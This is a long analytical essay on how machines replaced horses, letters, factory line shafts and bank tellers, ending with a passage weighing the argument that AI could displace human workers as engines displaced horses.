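Several machines replaced horses, at different times. Electric streetcars had replaced nearly all the horse-drawn streetcars in American cities by 1902, when the country had only 23,000 cars. Horses still moved most of the freight within cities until trucks became common, mainly after 1910. Nakicenovic left trucks out of his fit, although many of the horses in it must have pulled freight wagons. The number of mules off the farm more than doubled between 1900 and 1920, from about 174,000 to 378,000, so motor vehicles had not yet taken over whatever work they did.

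Farmers bought cars well before they bought tractors. According to Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*, many farms already had cars when only 3.6 percent had a tractor. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, more than the 4.1 million horses and mules left on farms, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

Farmers who owned tractors usually kept their horses. The 1925 USDA bulletin includes a survey of tractor-owning farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois. On average, the tractor did work that would have taken about 194 horse-days a year, while the farm's horses still worked about 450, so the tractor did roughly 30 percent of the work.

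Tractors were not always cheaper than horses. In 1920 the power to plow an acre cost $2.89 with horses and $2.07 with a tractor, not counting the driver's labor. In 1921 the cost with horses fell by nearly half, to $1.53, while the cost with a tractor was $1.70. A farmer who put off buying a tractor that year may have done so because horses were cheaper.

The decline in horses and mules depended as much on location as on date. Between 1920 and 1950, Kansas lost 85 percent of its farm horses and mules, while North Carolina lost 18 percent. Csorba (1959) explains in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that the South kept its mules longer because labor was cheap and a small field of cotton or tobacco did not earn enough to pay for a tractor and its implements unless the owner also did work for neighbors.

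Tractors also replaced animals task by task, starting with the heavy machines that had needed several animals and ending with light jobs such as planting and cultivating. In 1956 horses and mules still pulled the planters on about 12 percent of the acreage sown with corn and cotton planters. About a third of American farms used a horse or mule for at least one day that year, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days. By then many of the remaining animals did very little work, so a count of them overstates how much farmers still depended on them.

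### What a market share leaves out

By about 1930, cars had almost the whole market, so their share, f, had little room to rise, and the Fisher–Pry curve is nearly flat from then on. But Americans kept driving more, from 206 billion miles in 1930 to 719 billion in 1960, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Some analysts in about 1930 had thought that the car market was saturated.

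Nakicenovic explains this by dividing the car's history into two phases. Cars first took over the work of horse-drawn vehicles, which let their numbers rise very fast. Once that replacement was over, by 1930, they could grow only as fast as road transport itself. He found that the total number of road vehicles, counting an animal as one vehicle, had grown by about 4.2 percent a year since 1850, and that this rate did not change when the horses disappeared.

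Part of that growth came from cars doing things that horses could not. In the 1930s a horse-drawn vehicle covered 10 to 20 miles in a day and a motor vehicle 35 or more, so shops and tradesmen could serve customers over a wider area. People could also live farther from their work, and suburbs spread beyond the streetcar lines.

Builders had already surfaced 8 percent of American roads by 1905, when there were fewer than 80,000 motor vehicles, so the first surfaced roads were for horses. The surfaced share did not reach half until the 1940s. Total road mileage grew much less than traffic did, from 2.3 million miles in 1900 to 3.5 million in 1960.

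Cars also needed a new kind of fuel supply. Horses could find food and water almost anywhere, but early drivers could not count on finding gasoline or a mechanic outside town, even though oil companies already existed. Nakicenovic counts animal feed as a source of energy alongside coal and oil, and on that accounting oil overtook feed in the 1920s. Farms had 22 million fewer horses and mules in 1959 than in 1920, which freed the land that had grown their oats and hay for other uses. People who thought of the car as a faster carriage would have had little reason to consider its effect on farmland.

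When cars appeared, drivers had hardly any shared conventions, and early traffic rules protected horse traffic from cars. The law moved away from this protection as cars replaced horses. By 1949 the United States had 59 million licensed drivers.

Motor vehicles killed 36 people in 1900, 12,155 in 1920 and 31,204 in 1930. Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from about 45 in 1910 to 15 in 1930 and 5 in 1960, but people drove so much more that the yearly toll in 1960 was still above 36,000. Horses killed people too, but the federal series does not include those deaths, so it does not show the net effect of replacing horses with motor vehicles.

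### What people predicted around 1900

Few forecasts from the time are precise enough to score. Edison's remark that the horse was "doomed" was correct for transport, though he gave no date that anyone can check. He was also among the inventors who were enthusiastic about electric cars, but the vehicles that replaced horses mostly ran on gasoline.

The Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera* expected in January 1896 that cars would transform people's habits and clear the manure from the streets, and both happened. The *Waterford Star*'s forecast was about Ireland, so American counts can't show whether it was right. In the United States, town horses did go first, as the *Star* expected, and farm horses followed.

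The best-known prediction of the period is almost certainly fake. In the usual telling, *The Times* of London warned in 1894 that manure would bury every street in the city nine feet deep within 50 years, and an international conference on the problem then ended early because the experts saw no solution. People tell the story to argue that the experts were wrong to assume the trend would continue, and that some invention may solve today's problems as the car solved that one.

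Nobody has ever found the article. The story seems to go back to "The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894," a 2004 essay from the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank. *The Times* disowned the prediction in January 2018. The closest item it had printed was a June 1894 complaint about dust and mud. There is no evidence for the conference either, and Jefferson (2024) points out in *Horse Manure Fake News* that it would have predated the first recorded urban planning conferences by several years.

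Manure was a real nuisance. London had between 300,000 and 400,000 horses at the turn of the century, and one writer complained in 1893 that stable owners, who had once been able to sell manure, now had to get rid of it. Jefferson says that cities generally dealt with the problem through regulation and street cleaning, long before motor vehicles were widespread. He gives no figures, but if he is right, the parable overstates the car's role, since street sweepers had already largely dealt with the manure.

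### Scoring the five assumptions

The assumption that motor vehicles did the same work as the horses they replaced was wrong from the start for farm horses, but on the road it held up well for about thirty years. Nakicenovic writes that until the late 1920s most cars were "literally horseless carriages" and hardly needed to be more, since they did a carriage's job better than carriages did. The assumption held up much less well after that, when cars began to take long-distance passengers from the railroads.

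The assumption that demand would stay the same when cars replaced horses was far off. The number of horses and mules off farms peaked at about 3.5 million, and by 1930 there were 23 million cars. If each car had simply replaced one of these animals, the number of cars would have stopped growing before 1917.

The assumption that cars would operate in the same surroundings as horses was partly true at first, because cars could use the surfaced roads that towns had built for horses. It became less true every year, as filling stations, garages, driving rules and suburbs developed around the car. The electric car, for example, suited the city streets of 1900 but fell out of favor when people wanted to drive farther.

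Streetcars, cars, trucks and tractors each took over part of the horse's work over some seventy years, and together they eventually took over nearly all of it. Someone who expected the car alone to replace horses would have predicted their disappearance from farms much too early, but would have been right that horses would eventually lose nearly all their work.

Early buyers judged a car by whether it would get them to town faster and more cheaply than a horse. By the 1920s people were also buying cars for sport, social prestige, and the pleasure of owning one. Makers competed on electric starters and closed steel bodies, which mattered a great deal to buyers but had little to do with a horse's strengths.

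The analogy was therefore a much better guide to the fate of the horses than to the effects of the cars. A forecaster relying on it in 1910 could have correctly predicted that horses would be almost gone from city streets by 1930, but would have had no basis for predicting the 206 billion miles of driving or the 31,000 deaths that year.

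## E-mail, factory electric motors and cash machines: three replacements that went differently

Anyone who predicted in 1900 that engines would replace horses was eventually right. Replacement was less straightforward for letters, steam-driven factories and bank tellers. Around 1981, government analysts warned that electronic mail would reduce the volume of mail, but Americans sent nearly twice as much in 2000 as in 1981. Factory owners bought electric motors to save coal, and the coal savings turned out to be a small part of the benefit. Banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines but for decades employed at least as many tellers as before.

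### Forecasts of the end of the letter

In 1977 a committee appointed by Congress estimated that electronic messages and payments could eliminate a quarter of first-class letters by 1985, according to The Postal Record's *E-COM* (2023). A year later the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought that 20 to 50 percent might eventually disappear. In 1981 it warned in *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* that the Postal Service could need far fewer workers by 2000. Postal managers took the threat seriously. "We must control service," one told a conference on electronic mail in December 1980, according to FedSmith's *Mail Chauvinism* (2002).

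The most detailed forecast came from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that advised Congress, in *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982). OTA's analysts asked which kinds of mail could be sent electronically, rather than when e-mail would replace the post. They expected first-class mail to lose the most, since three-quarters of it was correspondence, checks, bills and financial statements. They assumed that mail would otherwise keep growing by 2 or 3 percent a year, then subtracted the pieces they expected to be sent electronically.

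On this basis they thought electronic systems could handle two-thirds or more of the mail. They predicted that total volume would probably peak within ten years and drop below the 1981 level of 110 billion pieces in the 1990s. Their forecast for 2000 was 70 to 110 billion pieces.

OTA forecast jobs just as carefully, separating the work in each group of workers that depends on the amount of mail from the work that doesn't. A rural carrier has to drive the route whether the van holds 200 letters or 2,000, so OTA treated 73 percent of that job as fixed. For clerks and mail handlers, who sort the mail, the fixed part was only 14 percent. Allowing for some growth in productivity, OTA concluded that the Postal Service would need 20 to 25 percent fewer workers in 2000 than the 667,000 it had in 1980. Clerks and handlers would lose perhaps two-fifths of their jobs, and rural carriers a tenth.

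### What happened to the mail

The first two columns of figures below are from OTA, the peaks are from the Postal Service's historical counts, and the last column is from *U.S. Postal Service Reports Fiscal Year 2025 Results* (2025).

| | 1980 | Forecast for 2000 | Peak | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mail | 106 billion | 70–110 billion | about 213 billion (2006) | 108.7 billion |
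| First-class mail | 60 billion | no single figure | about 104 billion (2001) | 42.0 billion |
| Packages | no figure | no figure | about 7.6 billion (2021) | 6.8 billion |

In 2000 the Postal Service handled about 208 billion pieces of mail, almost double the top of OTA's forecast range. It had nearly 790,000 career employees that year, whereas OTA had expected it to need between 500,000 and 534,000 workers in all.

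OTA expected people to switch much sooner than they did, but that explains only part of the error. If mail had grown by 3 percent a year from 1980 and electronic systems had taken none of it, the total in 2000 would have been about 191 billion, which is still less than the actual total. So demand for mail also grew faster than OTA assumed. Computers probably helped by letting companies print bills and address advertising by the million.

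First-class mail kept growing until 2001 and has since fallen by about 60 percent. Total mail volume dropped below 110 billion pieces in fiscal 2025, roughly three decades later than OTA expected, which put it close to the range OTA had forecast for 2000.

The mix of mail has changed a great deal, though. Advertising now outnumbers first-class mail, and packages bring in 40 percent of the Postal Service's revenue while making up only 6 percent of the pieces. Many of those packages come from online shops, so the internet has given carriers more packages to deliver as well as fewer letters. The decline has not been steady either. From April to June 2026, USPS (2026) counted 25.4 billion pieces, slightly more than a year earlier, because a rise in advertising outweighed falls in first-class mail and packages.

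### E-COM, the e-mail that came in an envelope

OTA distinguished between electronic mail that was sent by wire and printed at the receiving end, and electronic mail that stayed electronic all the way to the reader. The Postal Service chose the first kind, and in January 1982 it opened a service named E-COM, for Electronic Computer Originated Mail.

A company such as an insurer or a bank prepared at least 200 messages on its computer, each no more than two pages long, and had a telecommunications firm transmit them to one or more of 25 post offices. Staff there sorted the messages by ZIP code, printed them, folded them and sealed them in envelopes with a blue E-COM logo. A letter carrier delivered them with the rest of the mail. The Postal Record says the process took two days, one day less than an ordinary letter took.

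Customers sent 3.2 million E-COM messages in 1982, 15.3 million in 1983 and 23 million in 1984. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that the Postal Service lost $5.25 on each message in the first year. Postal Times' *E-COM* describes the system as a $40 million project. The Postal Service shut it down in September 1985 after nobody offered enough to buy it.

E-COM's designers had a good reason to use paper. Hardly anyone had a computer at home in 1982, so a company that wanted to reach all its customers had to send them something printed. Regulators also made the service worse than the Postal Service had planned. The Postal Service had wanted to run its own network and charge 15 cents, the price of a stamp when it proposed the service. The Postal Rate Commission refused to allow the network and set the price at 26 cents for the first page. It later recommended 52 cents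 and then 49, and the Postal Service's governors rejected both as too high for the market.

Even with kinder regulators, E-COM would probably not have lasted. Printing messages turned out to be useful only while recipients had no screens, and most private research money was already going into paperless systems. RCA, the electronics company, had forecast 25 billion printed electronic messages a year within two decades. OTA considered this too high but still told planners to allow for 7 to 17 billion.

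According to the Oxford English Dictionary, the first known use of "E-mail" is in a June 1979 magazine headline about the Postal Service's plans for E-COM.

### What e-mail did that letters had not

For e-mail, the most misleading of the five assumptions were same function and same demand. E-mail replaced many letters and bills, but people also used it for messages they would never have sent by post. Colleagues could settle a question by exchanging six replies in a morning. One person could write to a mailing list of thousands, attach a file that every recipient could edit, and search ten years of correspondence for a name. An e-mail address also became a way to prove identity, since most websites send a link there when someone forgets a password. Nobody could have estimated the demand for these uses by counting letters in 1982.

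The harms were new as well. Junk mail existed long before e-mail, but each piece costs the sender paper and postage. An extra e-mail costs almost nothing, so a swindle can be profitable even if it fools only one recipient in a million. This was partly foreseeable. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an advertisement to about 400 users of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and many of them complained. But forecasters estimating how many letters the Postal Service would lose to e-mail had no reason to ask how people would use messages that cost almost nothing to send.

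OTA largely avoided assuming that e-mail would replace the post as a whole, and that part of its work has held up best. First-class mail lost the most, as OTA expected, and the Postal Service still delivers to every address.

### How factories got rid of the line shaft

Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected this shaft to shorter ones, and more belts ran from those to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, and that all the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a whole room, and just turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's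 power.

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883. Salesmen promised owners that motors would cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 percent, and engineers praised electricity as a way to bring power from a distant waterfall. Both groups thought of the motor as a better steam engine, and factories at first used it as one.

At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the electric motors stood in the basement beside the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Upstairs, the shafts, belts and pulleys had not changed. This was reasonable because the owners had already paid for the shafts, knew their faults and needed to change only one end of the system. One shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

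In the 1890s, some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, or roughly 120 feet per motor. Workers could now shut down one department while the others ran. Architects also gained some freedom in laying out factories, because a wire can turn a corner much more easily than a shaft. In 1897, a bicycle company in Connecticut built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts.

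The last step was to put a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. In the 1890s most of them advised against it because it could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as a shared motor. Machines in a group seldom all need full power at once, so a shared motor only has to handle their average load plus a safety margin, while a motor that serves one machine has to handle that machine's maximum. A shop with one 10-horsepower motor might therefore have to buy 50 to 70 horsepower of small ones.

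With the shafts gone, owners could arrange machines in the order the work moved through them. They could also run cranes overhead, put in skylights and keep the place clean, because oil no longer dripped from the ceiling. The Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output had risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers were proud of their new motors, so their figures may be too high.

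Coal savings were the wrong measure of the value of electric motors, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product. Even a factory that halved its energy bill would have cut its costs by at most 1.5 percent. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

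### Thirty years to reach three-quarters

Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. The Fisher–Pry curve, which worked fairly well for town horses and cars, also works here. Fitted to the shares for 1909 and 1919, it gives 79 percent for 1929, almost exactly right, but 9 percent for 1899, about double the real share. The replacement therefore began more slowly than the curve implies. At the curve's rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 36 years, nearly three times as long as cars took to replace non-farm horses.

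The curve counts a motor in the basement of the Taftville mill the same as a motor on every machine, so it can't show when factories switched to the second system, called unit drive. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system, so Devine infers from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. Toolmakers first had to redesign their machines, and power companies had to supply cheap electricity to factories that could not afford their own generators.

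Productivity jumped at about that time. Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturers raised their output by 64 percent while hours worked fell by 5 percent. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that manufacturing output relative to labor and capital combined grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The speedup was broad, occurring in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

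### David's analogy between the dynamo and the computer

Paul David, an economist at Stanford, used the slow electrification of factories as an analogy for computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer," that nobody should be surprised. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his central comparison, that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's lamp and first power stations as David's readers were from the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and the gains in factories were still 20 years away. David blamed much of the delay on old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable.

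American productivity growth did pick up in the later 1990s, which made David look farsighted. Pethokoukis has since applied the argument to AI. But people often infer too much from the analogy. It shows that a technology can have large effects after decades of small ones, but not that a particular technology will, because one that is never going to raise productivity has also produced no gains after 20 years. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David called his position that of a "cautious optimist" and wrote that nothing guarantees the gains will arrive.

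David and Wright also argue that electricity alone does not adequately explain the 1920s boom. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had immigrated to the United States. The First World War and then new laws cut this off, and by the 1920s an hour of industrial labor cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to choose workers more carefully, keep them longer and reorganize their work, whether or not their machines ran on electricity.

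Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) raise a broader challenge in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth*. They compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity. The gains varied widely between countries and industries. If David's story were mainly about the effect of motors on factories, we would expect a similar pattern wherever factories installed them. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, also find that American productivity as a whole grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than older estimates suggest.

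Records from individual factories offer a more direct test. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Electrified mills were 12 percent more productive than the others, but that may be because better managers bought motors sooner. Damron therefore compared each mill with itself before and after electrification, and still found a gain of 9 percent. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also did better than mills that combined it with steam or water, as David's account predicts, although better management could also explain this difference.

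Damron had no floor plans to show that the mills gained by rearranging their machines. He inferred this mainly by ruling out other explanations. The electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make better cloth, and their extra machinery and power accounted for little of the gain.

A 9 percent gain is substantial for one mill but small next to manufacturing's overall gain in the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If that meant a quarter of all factories switched and each gained 9 percent, manufacturing would have gained a little over 2 percent. The estimates that David and Wright use put the decade's total gain at 76 percent. The 2 percent calculation is crude, and David would stress that it omits new factories designed around motors and older ones that went from group drive to unit drive. Even so, those factories would have to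 account for a great deal of the gain if electricity is the main explanation.

Early buyers were right to assume that the electric motor would do the steam engine's job. They expected too little of it because they also assumed that the factory building would stay the same, and because they judged the motor by its coal bill. Someone who avoided both mistakes in 1900 could still have expected too much by predicting that the gains would come within five years.

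### Cash machines and bank tellers

The name "automated teller machine" (ATM) is itself a replacement analogy, and in the early 1970s many people took it literally. *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a blog post from the financial software company MX, cites a 1973 *New York Times* article in which experts expected the machines to replace up to 75 percent of tellers.

The economist James Bessen later pieced together figures on cash machines and tellers from many sources for a 2015 article, "Toil and Technology," which Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarizes. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015).

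Bessen's explanation had two parts. First, the machines took over much of the work of handing out cash and accepting deposits, so the average urban branch needed 13 tellers in 2004, down from 20 in 1988. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, according to ATM Marketplace. Second, the tellers' other work, such as dealing with unusual requests and selling loans and credit cards, became more valuable to the bank. In economists' terms, the machines substituted for tellers in counting out banknotes and complemented them in the rest of the job.

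These figures don't quite add up, though people often repeat them as if they did. Cutting tellers per branch from 20 to 13 leaves 65 percent of the tellers, and a 43 percent increase in branches brings the total back to only 93 percent of the original. Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the number of tellers level. The gap may exist because the teller counts cover slightly different years and include branches outside cities. Still, Bessen's mechanism better explains why teller jobs did not collapse than why they increased.

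It is also not certain that the machines caused the new branches. For much of the 20th century, American law restricted where banks could open branches. States relaxed these rules in the 1980s, and Congress removed most of the remaining barriers between states in 1994, so banks would probably have opened many of the new branches even without the machines. If so, cash machines may have eliminated more jobs than the totals show, because jobs at branches opened after deregulation offset the loss.

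The increase was also small. An extra 27,000 tellers over 17 years is growth of about 0.3 percent a year. The American labor force was growing by more than 1 percent a year over the same period, so tellers' share of it fell.

### When the story stops

Many people who cite Bessen's 2015 article end their account in that year, but the number of tellers had already begun to fall by then.

| Year | Cash machines | Tellers |
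|---|---|---|
| 1970 | almost none | just under 300,000 |
| 1985 | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 352,000 | 527,000 |
| 2010 | roughly 400,000 | about 600,000 |
| 2023 | no figure | about 350,000 |

The figures for 1970 and 2010 come from *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and the 2023 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sources may define a teller differently, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop after 2010 is far too large for differing definitions to explain.

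The smartphone is a more likely cause of the fall in teller jobs than the cash machine, since most cash machines were already in place by 2002. Cash machines took over some of the tellers' work, but customers still had reasons to go into a branch. With a banking app, they could move money, pay bills and deposit a check by photographing it at home, so they needed branches less. Banks could then close the branches that had kept tellers employed. The phone may not be the whole explanation, because banks were also merging and cutting costs after the 2008 financial crisis.

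The lesson people draw from cash machines depends on when they look. In the mid-1990s bank employment was falling after a wave of failures and mergers, and an observer might well have put part of the blame on cash machines. By 2010 the same observer would have said that automation had created teller jobs, and by 2023 that it had destroyed them. The cash machine hardly changed over those years. A forecast that technology would replace tellers would have looked wrong for four decades and then reasonable, while a forecast that cash machines would replace them would still look poor.

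The years chosen for comparison also matter. Teller jobs have fallen by roughly two-fifths since 2010. They are still about a sixth above their level in 1970, before the machines spread, though the American workforce has roughly doubled since then. OTA's mail forecast was wrong by about 100 billion pieces for its target year but nearly right 25 years later. A postal manager who had followed it in 1982 and cut the workforce by a fifth would have had far too few people to deliver the mail in 2000.

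## The argument that human workers will go the way of the horse

Cash machines took over part of the teller's job and left the rest to people. The comparison with horses is about what happens when machines can do the rest too. For most of the 19th century, horses worked alongside new machines and their numbers kept rising. Then engines became able to do nearly everything people kept horses for. Some economists and AI researchers think machines could replace human workers in the same way.

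### From Leontief to Jones

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of horses in 1966 to illustrate what technology would do to workers, according to the essay *Learning more from horse employment history*. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) also used horses to show how productivity statistics can mislead. If you divide the annual harvest by the number of horses on farms, the horses seem to become more productive every year that tractors replace them, and they seem most productive just before their owners get rid of them. High output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe.

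Leontief made the full argument in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that steam and electricity had replaced muscle, which made people's minds more valuable and pushed up wages for two centuries, but that computers were now replacing mental work too. He thought a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, and that the role of human labor was "bound to diminish," as the horse's had. Wage cuts would only delay this, just as a farmer could have put off buying a tractor by cutting the horses' oats, because tractors could keep improving while the oats could be cut only so far. He considered creative imagination the only irreplaceable human faculty.

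Leontief's timing was poor. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that past experience was no longer a reliable guide to technological change. American unemployment passed 10 percent that year and seemed to climb higher with every recession. But as *Learning more from horse employment history* points out, it stopped climbing there, and it has mostly stayed far below that level since.

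The philosopher Nick Bostrom revived the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reproduced in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, he explains why a long record of benefiting from technology need not last. Carriages and plows made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. If machines likewise go from complementing human workers to replacing them, wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. The forecast depends on conditions that *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, lists as cheap substitutes for human labor that arrive quickly, little regulation, and strong protection of property.

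In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee accepted that machines had replaced horses but doubted that human workers would meet the same fate. They wrote that Leontief had missed important differences between people and horses, including that people can vote. That is unfair to Leontief, who had written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to vote, they could have got Congress to pay for their pasture out of the military budget. All three men thought that politics would decide how people live if demand for human labor disappeared.

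Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, added in a short December 2025 essay called "Horses" that engines improved steadily but matched horses suddenly. *Step changes from steady progress* summarizes his argument that engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years, and for most of that time horses felt no effect. Then, Jones wrote, 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He hopes people will get two decades, as the horses did, but expects less time, judging by how fast Anthropic's own model is taking over his job.

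### The premises

Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. Employers pay for human work only while no substitute does it as well for less.
2. AI, with robots where necessary, will become able to do all the work people are paid for, including any new kinds of work.
3. The cost of having AI do it will fall below what a person needs to live on.
4. Too few customers will pay extra for a human to make a difference, and governments won't force them to.
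5. So most people will be unable to live on what they can earn.

The argument depends on the word "all" in its second premise. The leading AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* quotes a definition of it as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work." Outperforming humans at most work isn't enough for this argument, because the work that AI can't do may become very well paid.

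The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. It concerns wages, and people can have other income.

### How sudden was it?

Jones overstates the decline in horses. In the USDA census series, the number of horses and mules on farms fell 60 percent, from 18.9 million in 1930 to 7.6 million in 1950. Horses alone fell by the same percentage, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million. Even in 1959, the combined number was only 84 percent below its 1930 level. American farms did lose nearly 90 percent of their horses and mules, but over the longer period from 1920 to 1959.

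Other writers have been careless with these numbers too. Bostrom gives 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The first figure must include mules, but Csorba gives 6.2 million horses and mules still on farms in 1952. Brynjolfsson and McAfee say the number grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while the census shows it growing fivefold, from 4.3 million to 21.5 million.

The shape of the decline matters more than these slips. Farms lost about 560,000 horses and mules a year between 1920 and 1940, 630,000 a year in the 1940s and 490,000 a year in the 1950s, which is close to a straight line on a graph. The percentage lost each year rose from about 3 percent in the first period to about 10 percent in the 1950s, mainly because the total shrank while the yearly loss stayed similar.

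Jones's other example is chess, where computers gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. According to Jones, a grandmaster who won nine games in ten against the best computers was losing nine in ten a decade later. The chess rating system lets us check this. A player who leads an opponent by *d* points has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. For a score of 0.9, the term 10^(−d/400) has to equal 1/9, so *d* is 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. For a score of 0.1 the player has to be 382 points behind. The whole swing is about 763 points, and at 50 points a year that takes a little over 15 years. Doing it in ten would take 76 points a year. Draws make matters slightly worse for Jones, since a player who *wins* nine games in ten and draws some of the others scores more than 0.9 and starts from a bigger lead.

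His general point survives the correction, though. This is what a steady 50 points a year does to a human player whose own strength stays the same:

| Time | Human's lead in points | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before parity | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 years before | 500 | 95% |
| 5 years before | 250 | 81% |
| Parity | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | −250 | 19% |
| 10 years after | −500 | 5% |

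In the first ten years of the table, the human's score falls by 5 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a few bad results. In the ten years around parity it falls by 62 points, although the computers are improving no faster. The curve has the same mathematical form as the Fisher–Pry substitution curve, on which cars took about 13 years to go from 10 to 90 percent and factory motors took about 36. Steady progress can therefore reverse a result quickly, but how quickly depends on the rate of progress.

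It is harder to say whether jobs behave like chess. Chess is a single task with a single rating, and being cheaper doesn't help a player win. A farm horse did many jobs, and tractors caught up with it at a different time in each. Early gasoline tractors were huge and could plow but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The first general-purpose model that could, the McCormick-Deering Farmall, came out in 1924. In 1940, more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Even if tractors overtook horses quickly at each job, doing so at different times over several decades, on farms of different sizes, could produce something like the straight line in the census. AI could take over an office job made up of 30 tasks just as gradually, unless it matches human workers at most of them at about the same time.

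### Complements that turn into substitutes

Horses had stayed in demand through several inventions that seemed likely to make them obsolete. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of English canals, where a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo as on a road. Some observers expected demand for horses to fall sharply. But people shipped much more because transport was cheaper, and demand for horses held steady or grew.

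Railroads replaced coach horses but increased the demand for cart horses. In early 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 there was one. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because goods that arrived by train still had to be carted from the station to people's doors.

Economists often describe the replacement of workers by machines with task models, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. These models divide production into tasks, each done by people or machines depending on which is cheaper. Automating a task takes work away from people. It also makes the finished product cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do, and new tasks may appear. Wages can rise or fall, and they are more likely to fall when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

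Suppose an insurance claim involves ten steps that each take a clerk six minutes, so a clerk handles one claim an hour. Software then takes over nine of the steps at almost no cost, and the clerk handles ten claims an hour. If the number of claims stays the same, nine in ten clerks lose their jobs. If the number grows tenfold, all the clerks keep their jobs, and they may earn more because their step is now the only one in short supply. But once software can do the last step for 50 cents, employers have no reason to pay a clerk more than 50 cents a claim, or $5 an hour.

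In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes the same pattern for a whole economy. Automation probably raises wages until it passes some threshold, and then wages suddenly collapse. If so, good wages in a half-automated economy are weak evidence for either side of the argument, because both sides expect them.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks machines will always complement human workers, though which people and what work they complement will change. He gives the example of a doctor who becomes a therapist, friend and motivational coach, paid by patients who have grown rich by working with machines. This assumes that the last step still done by people will never be automated. A similar prediction in a 1915 tractor sales booklet, that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs, held for about 40 years.

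### Comparative advantage and the price of oats

The standard reply to this argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues used it in 2015 to argue that most workers will still have useful tasks however capable machines become.

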